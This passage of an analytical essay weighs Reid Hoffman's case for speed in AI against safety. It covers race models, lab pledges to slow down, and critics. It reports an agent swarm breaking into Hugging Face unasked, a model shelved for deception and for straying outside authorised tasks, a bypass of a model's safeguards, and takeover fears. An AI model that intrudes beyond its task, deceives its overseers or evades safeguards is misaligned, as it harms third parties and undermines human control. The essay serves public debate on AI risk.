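He was more critical of his own industry on its responsibility to the public. He said technology companies used to see themselves as pirates, but could no longer build something that changes people's lives and say "just trust us". He wanted them to explain their intentions and listen to the public's concerns, for example about children. He called this the "minimum beginning of responsibility", but did not say what a company should do if the public wanted it to slow down. He thought the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was doing the best work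 in the world.

During the interview, the host also asked "Reid AI", a digital copy of Hoffman, what Hoffman had changed his mind about most. It answered that it was the speed of progress in generative AI. Hoffman disagreed, saying he had not changed his mind about AI in twelve years. He said he had been surprised by how slowly journalists and academics were coming to see its benefits.

### *Superagency* and the brakes

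Hoffman's fullest defence of speed is *Superagency*, which he wrote with Greg Beato and published in January 2025. It favours iterative deployment, or releasing AI systems in successive versions and correcting them based on what use reveals. One chapter is called "Innovation Is Safety". The example is again cars, where better brakes improved safety and also let people drive faster because they could still stop in time.

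Applied to AI, the argument is that millions of users will find faults that a lab's own testers miss, that the lab will correct them in the next version, and that what it learns will make more capable systems safer to build. Hoffman made a similar point in Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, saying that first versions are flawed and improve with use. He called himself a "tech optimist", not a "tech utopian", and set himself apart from the "zoomers", who see little need for caution.

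The brakes example shows that safety and speed can support each other, but not how people will use the extra safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled most of the benefit. A lab could similarly take a more reliable model as a reason to release a more powerful one sooner. The example also works only if the brakes are in place before the car is going fast enough to need them.

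Hoffman also argued at the time that democracies must lead. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had just released a model that competed with OpenAI's o1, and he told Fortune (2025) that this showed why it was "crucial for America to continue to be at the forefront". He added that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had needed access to ChatGPT. If so, American labs were helping a competitor keep up, and going faster would not widen their lead by as much as he hoped, though they might still prefer a small lead to none.

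### Learning takes time

The blogger Scott Alexander had made the main objection to iterative deployment two years before *Superagency*, in reply to an OpenAI statement defending its gradual releases. Alexander accepted that society could adapt better to a series of modest steps than to one large one. But he wrote that a lab that really wanted this would release a model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and GPT-4 followed in March. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of them. The safety researchers Alexander spoke to said they were already fully occupied with existing models.

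Alexander also doubted that a lab could gain a lead by hurrying and later use it for safety work. He argued that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so all the labs had advanced together and left less time for safety research. The changes in which lab leads since 2025 fit that description well.

Hoffman's best reply is that people soon stop learning much by waiting. Some faults appear only in a stronger model, and more time spent on its predecessor won't reveal them. At a Fortune conference on 7 December 2026, he said, "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities" (quoted by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*). A lab can also study one model while it builds the next, and if it waits alone, its competitors will release theirs anyway.

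This means no lab can meet Alexander's standard as he worded it, since no one will ever learn everything about a model. A lab could meet a more modest standard by waiting until it has fixed the serious faults it already knows about, which takes time more than foresight. How long depends on the fault. A lab can correct a rude chatbot within days, and it would give up a lot by waiting six months to do so. If a model helps people break into computer networks, the lab can change the model quickly, but everyone else needs time to repair their networks.

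### Room for two winners

In June 2026 Rana el Kaliouby, an AI investor whose fund Hoffman has backed, asked him on her podcast whether it mattered if OpenAI or Anthropic went public first. Hoffman thought it didn't. He said there was plenty of room for both, although people like to describe such rivalries as "cage matches" that only one side can win. He considered Anthropic strong in programming and compared ChatGPT to Google's search engine.

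This seems to conflict with his 2023 statement that speed to scale decides who wins. The two are consistent if labs are racing to join a small group of giants, and Hoffman does think that others will fail. He called xAI a "complete train wreck" at building models, and he expected startups that add only a thin layer to another company's model to lose their business to that company. Still, room for two winners weakens the argument for wasting money, which assumes that second place is worth little. Hoffman was defending valuations of about a trillion dollars for each lab, and a lab that can be worth that much in second place has room to take more care.

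Hoffman still defended the spending. When el Kaliouby asked whether investors were subsidising the cost of AI, he said "we're definitely subsidizing growth" and pointed out that Amazon had made little or no profit for a very long time. He said even a 3% chance of finding a business as good as Google's search advertising would be "huge". He was less sure what would protect such a business from competitors. He expected brand and trust to matter more than before, doubted that training data would keep others out, and left open what role network effects, which are central to *Blitzscaling*, would play.

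A few days before the interview, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the company had pulled them from the market. *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Hoffman objected mainly to how the government had acted. It had not explained why it was punishing Anthropic and not OpenAI, and he wanted predictable rules. But he agreed that governments should intervene when necessary against major threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

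### Slowing down without stopping

Hoffman went further in September. *AI for All Americans* (Hoffman, 2026) says there is "genuine existential risk" and that it is "genuinely complicated". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower progress on the most powerful models and for independent evaluators inside labs, and Altman had agreed with much of this. Hoffman applauded both men but complained that they had left out how ordinary Americans would benefit.

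Hoffman rejected two "extreme" camps. One wants a moratorium, which he said would require an unrealistic degree of global cooperation and would hand power to less accountable governments, such as China's. The other believes that "speed is safety", because whoever builds the most capable systems sets the rules, and American values are better than the alternatives. Hoffman complained that these accelerationists promise abundance "eventually" to workers who may lose their jobs in 2027, but rarely offer to bear any of the burden themselves.

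The "Innovation Is Safety" chapter of *Superagency* makes a different claim from the accelerationists' "speed is safety". The chapter is about learning from use, which could happen at many speeds, while the accelerationists' argument is about who develops advanced AI first. Hoffman is closer to them on that subject than his criticism suggests, since he also warns that societies which fail to harness AI will be at the mercy of those that do. Unlike them, he accepts some delay for the sake of safety and of the people who bear the burdens. He thinks, for example, that a town should be free to refuse a data centre or demand a better deal.

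His objection to a moratorium also applies to the slower pace he applauds. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, power still shifts in the same direction, only more gradually. Hoffman could answer that a country with a lead can give up part of it for safety and keep the rest, whereas an indefinite halt would use up all of it. That is reasonable, but it depends on how many months ahead the country is and how many it would lose by slowing down, and his essay gives neither figure.

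Hoffman's view of the danger changed most. In 2023 he called the fears "overblown", and in 2024 he spoke of a "science fiction side" that deserved some attention. By 2026 he was writing that experts were debating the risk to human survival in good faith. He also moved from opposing a six-month pause to welcoming a slower pace, though he did so after the heads of both labs he has invested in had proposed or accepted one. He has supported safety testing and opposed a complete halt since 2023.

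### Prediction and preparation

In December, Hoffman denied that slowing down would let people "perfectly predict what the future looks like". Lichtenberg introduces the remark more broadly, saying that Hoffman "still doesn't want anyone to slow down". But someone can doubt that slowing down allows perfect prediction and still want a slower pace for other reasons, so the remark does not necessarily contradict what Hoffman wrote in September. He also said that "speed is essentially what matters", but he was advising founders to make decisions quickly, a lesson from his time at PayPal, and not discussing how fast AI should advance.

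Hoffman's 2026 statements are in tension, though they do not contradict each other. He wants evaluators inside labs to find out what a model might do before the public gets it. That is a kind of prediction, and evaluators do it better with more time. If he meant his remark as a general argument against slowing down, it counts against the proposals he had applauded three months earlier.

Hoffman's own forecast for 2027 is also a reason to slow down. He expects a "cyber hurricane", and mentioned as an early sign the October attacks that overheated supermarket refrigerators across France. He thought Iran was responsible, as the French government does, though Iran denies it. He also thought the attackers had probably used open-weight models stripped of their safety limits. In July he had published an essay, "Asymmetric Cyber Warfare is Here", on the idea that AI helps attackers before it helps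 defenders, and that the years in between are the dangerous ones.

Hoffman proposes devoting more computing power and work to defence. That should help with software, where AI can find and repair weaknesses quickly. He admits that the encryption built into chips is slower and harder to fix. He is also right that a pause by careful labs would not take away the models attackers already have. But open-weight models trail the best ones, so slower progress at the frontier would probably delay the attackers' next models too. Defenders would have more time to replace their hardware, even if nobody could predict the attacks any better.

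## Does the case for speed hold when the cost is safety?

When a company blitzscales, the money it wastes belongs mostly to investors who agreed to the risk. Critics of the frontier labs say that an AI race also sacrifices care, which endangers people who never agreed to that risk. A venture fund that loses $100 million on one startup can make it back on another. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack had no say in taking the risk and owns no shares that would have paid off.

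In principle, a lab could waste money without cutting back on safety, for example by hiring twice as many safety testers as it needed. But some safety work takes time no matter how much a lab spends. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

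Ordinary blitzscaling can hurt outsiders and customers too. PayPal let complaints pile up, but it could answer them later. Causing damage first and fixing it later makes much less sense when nobody can undo it.

### What the book says about responsibility

In *Responsible Blitzscaling*, a chapter of their 2018 book, Hoffman and Yeh accept that a company's duties go beyond obeying the law and serving its shareholders. They ask founders to imagine what their company would do to society if it became a global giant. They write that John D. Rockefeller might not have realised what Standard Oil's growth would do to the climate. They call a growing company "culpably negligent" if it never considers such effects and the worst happens.

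*Blitzscaling* sorts risks by whether they are known or unknown, and systemic or nonsystemic. A nonsystemic risk affects at most part of a system, while a systemic risk can damage or destroy all of it. The book's examples of systemic risk include nuclear war and synthetic biology, but not AI. It says that preventing nuclear war deserves great effort even if nobody can eliminate the risk, and that someone could use synthetic biology to start a pandemic.

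The chapter describes four responses:

- Act decisively now. After a guest wrecked a host's home in 2011, Airbnb promised to cover up to $50,000 of damage.
- Use a temporary fix. PayPal paid for credit card fraud itself until it had better ways to detect it.
- Commit to acting later. PayPal put off work on illegal transactions while it had few payments to check.
- "Let it burn", if the risk is unknown and nonsystemic.

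"Systemic" covers very different dangers here. In the Airbnb and PayPal examples, the system at risk is the company or its market, whereas nuclear war threatens everyone. A company has a strong reason to prevent its own collapse, but less reason to prevent harm that would leave it rich and other people worse off. To deal with that kind of harm, Hoffman and Yeh mainly advise founders to change the business model, or choose another business, while the company is still small.

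By their definition, losing control of advanced AI is a systemic risk. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A lab whose own staff believe this cannot leave the problem for later. At the least, it should commit to acting before the danger becomes unmanageable.

The chapter is less helpful when acting would make a company lose the race. Hoffman and Yeh warn that a competitor might seize the first-scaler advantage while a company stops to fix things. They therefore tell fast-growing companies to ask which problems will be impossible, not just difficult, to fix later, but nobody yet knows whether alignment will be one of them.

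### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. Going slowly costs a lab 5 and going fast costs 20. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it has an 80% chance.

If both labs go slowly, each can expect 50 − 5 = 45, and if both go fast, each can expect 50 − 20 = 30. If only one goes fast, it can expect 80 − 20 = 60 and the slow lab can expect 20 − 5 = 15. Each lab therefore gains 15 by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both go fast and each can expect 30 instead of 45.

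So far, only the labs and their investors lose. Now suppose each fast lab also has a 1% chance of causing 5,000 in harm to outsiders, an expected loss of 50.

| Invented example | Lab A | Lab B | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 45 | 45 | 0 | 90 |
| Only A fast | 60 | 15 | −50 | 25 |
| Both fast | 30 | 30 | −100 | −40 |

The two labs together lose 30 from the race, and outsiders lose 100. The total falls from 90 to −40, but neither lab has a reason to change its decision, because neither bears the outsiders' loss.

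Making the labs liable could help. If each had to pay for more than 30% of the harm it caused, its expected bill would exceed the 15 it gains from speed. But a lab competing for a prize of 100 probably could not pay even 30% of 5,000. If it could lose at most 100 before going bankrupt, its expected bill would be only 1, and it would still go fast. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control. Such lawsuits can discourage a lab from risking accidents it could pay for, but they do much less to discourage it from risking a catastrophe.

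The example leaves out the public benefit of getting AI sooner, which is central to Hoffman's case for speed. If two fast labs brought outsiders more than 130 in extra benefits, the race would be worthwhile. But the labs would race with or without that benefit, so their racing isn't evidence that the public gains.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by giving up safety rather than by spending money. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When µ is large, capability matters more and a team gains relatively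 little by skimping on safety.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), and if µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

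Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when each knows everyone's. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

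In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams and more enmity between them raise the danger. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, a result they call surprising. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

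In the invented example, the labs race because other people bear the harm, but the teams in this model cut safety even though they get nothing if a disaster happens. So even a lab that fully shares the danger may take too much risk if it badly wants to beat its rivals.

The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, whereas the lead among today's labs keeps changing. They count only the winner's safety and omit outsiders and regulators. In *AI arms race*, commenters on the forum LessWrong added that developers need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all, and that the model could include a government regulator.

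In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to knowing nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now publish benchmark results and can test each other's models, which puts them nearer the bottom row of the table. Secrecy might reduce the pressure, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it would also make it harder for the labs to trust each other enough to agree on limits.

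### What the labs did in 2026

Such competition should make it hard for a lab to keep a promise to slow down alone. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November the organisers of a public statement included this among their complaints against Anthropic. Hoffman and Yeh's third response to risk is to commit now to acting later, and Anthropic withdrew such a commitment as the danger it had described came closer.

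The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from AI, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it the day before Anthropic went public. According to the statement, the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nate Soares, whose institute wants to halt the race, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI progress as "Beff Jezos". The signatories agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is misleading, but they are unlikely to agree on how fast the company should develop AI. The withdrawn commitment is stronger evidence than the signatures, though it doesn't show that Anthropic tested any particular model less carefully.

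Lab employees also say competition stops the labs from slowing down. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

Amodei (2026) took up their phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was now speeding up its own development. He pointed to an attack that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

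Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours.

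Both labs in the invented example would ask for the same thing, since each does better if both slow down. But a lab that is ahead might also want rules that protect its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the labs to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern.

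Altman accepted part of this challenge. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and that it would let in outside evaluators. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Altman says he welcomes a federal framework, so he may object to separate state rules more than to audits. Even so, it is odd for a lab that wants the whole industry restrained to fight a rule that would also bind its competitors.

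What the labs gave up voluntarily is better evidence of their intentions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier development. Altman also postponed the company's share sale, saying OpenAI had too much safety work to do, though its heavy losses might have been another reason to wait.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had already lost the revenue lead to Anthropic, so it had a strong commercial reason to release the model anyway. Its decision is the best evidence in 2026 that a lab can put safety first during a race.

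The delay was probably not very expensive, however. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so the decision benefited both OpenAI's customers and the public. A lab would find it harder to withhold a model that customers loved and that mainly endangered other people.

### Does a careful lab need to lead?

Anthropic's main reply to its critics is that a careful lab can improve the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the leading lab. For example, OpenAI admitted outside evaluators after Anthropic had done so.

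Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Like Hoffman, he considers a pause infeasible and fears that it would help authoritarian states. He says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. He also proposes laws that would require risk assessments and audits, and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

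Others want careful labs to gain a lead and then use it for safety work. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says Scott Alexander now wants to keep this option open, although in 2023 Alexander doubted that hurrying would give a lab a usable lead. A careful lab would build a very powerful model as early as possible, work on its safety, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan, since both trust the "good guys" to get there first. Amodei says his own race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

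Whether a careful lab should race depends on which models can cause a disaster. In another invented example, a careful lab that moves fast has a 1% chance of building a disastrous model, and a careless lab that moves fast has a 2% chance. The careful lab could cut its risk to zero by going slowly, but its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 20%.

| Invented chance of disaster | Both race | Careful lab slows down |
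|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's model can cause one | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Either lab's model can cause one | About 3% | 2% |

The careful lab makes the world slightly safer by racing if only the winner matters, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, but it should slow down if either lab's model can cause a disaster. The first case fits the fear that one superintelligent system will decide everyone's future. The Hugging Face attack fits the second, because OpenAI's agents could break into another company without first winning a race. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other labs, including his own.

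Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, rejects the case for staying at the frontier. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that leading labs should stop using their computing power to improve models, and that he doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely.

### Critics who use other words

Few of these critics mention blitzscaling. O'Reilly does, but he objects mainly to investors choosing winners before customers can. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for its criticism of social media, comes closer to connecting Hoffman's strategy with safety. The center calls Hoffman the creator of the blitzscaling playbook in its introduction to *FEED DROP*, an interview between him and its co-founder Aza Raskin, and says it has criticised the "move fast" mentality he championed.

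Raskin told Hoffman that companies were releasing AI "under the maximum incentives to cut corners on safety". He sees the same problem in social media, where each company adds a harmful feature because a competitor will if it doesn't. Hoffman replied that pause letters were "frankly dumb", because people who care about humanity might slow down while others carried on. Both men describe much the same race, but Raskin concludes that companies must find a way to coordinate, while Hoffman doubts that a letter could make them.

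The journalist Karen Hao describes a similar pattern in her book *Empire of AI*, but she writes of "empire" and "scale". Deck (2025) explains in *The True Threat of OpenAI* that Hao criticises OpenAI for pursuing ever larger models, which need more data, water and land. Building larger models overlaps with blitzscaling but differs from it, because a lab could also build enormous models slowly.

Hao focuses on harm that has already happened. In 2021 Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan worker for an OpenAI contractor, had to review 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month, some of it describing child abuse, for less than $13 a day. He became depressed and his wife left him. The work was for an OpenAI filter that would block such material, so a measure to protect users harmed a worker who helped develop it. Hao also reports on Uruguayans who opposed a Google data centre during a drought.

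She does not expect AI to develop agency of its own, so she doesn't share Amodei's fear of losing control of it. She said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that a remote possibility of great benefits cannot justify irreversible damage now. Hoffman and Yeh's framework would probably class the harms she describes as nonsystemic, because each affects one group of workers or one region. That ranking may be sensible, but it gives a company in a hurry little reason to help people who are neither its customers nor its investors.
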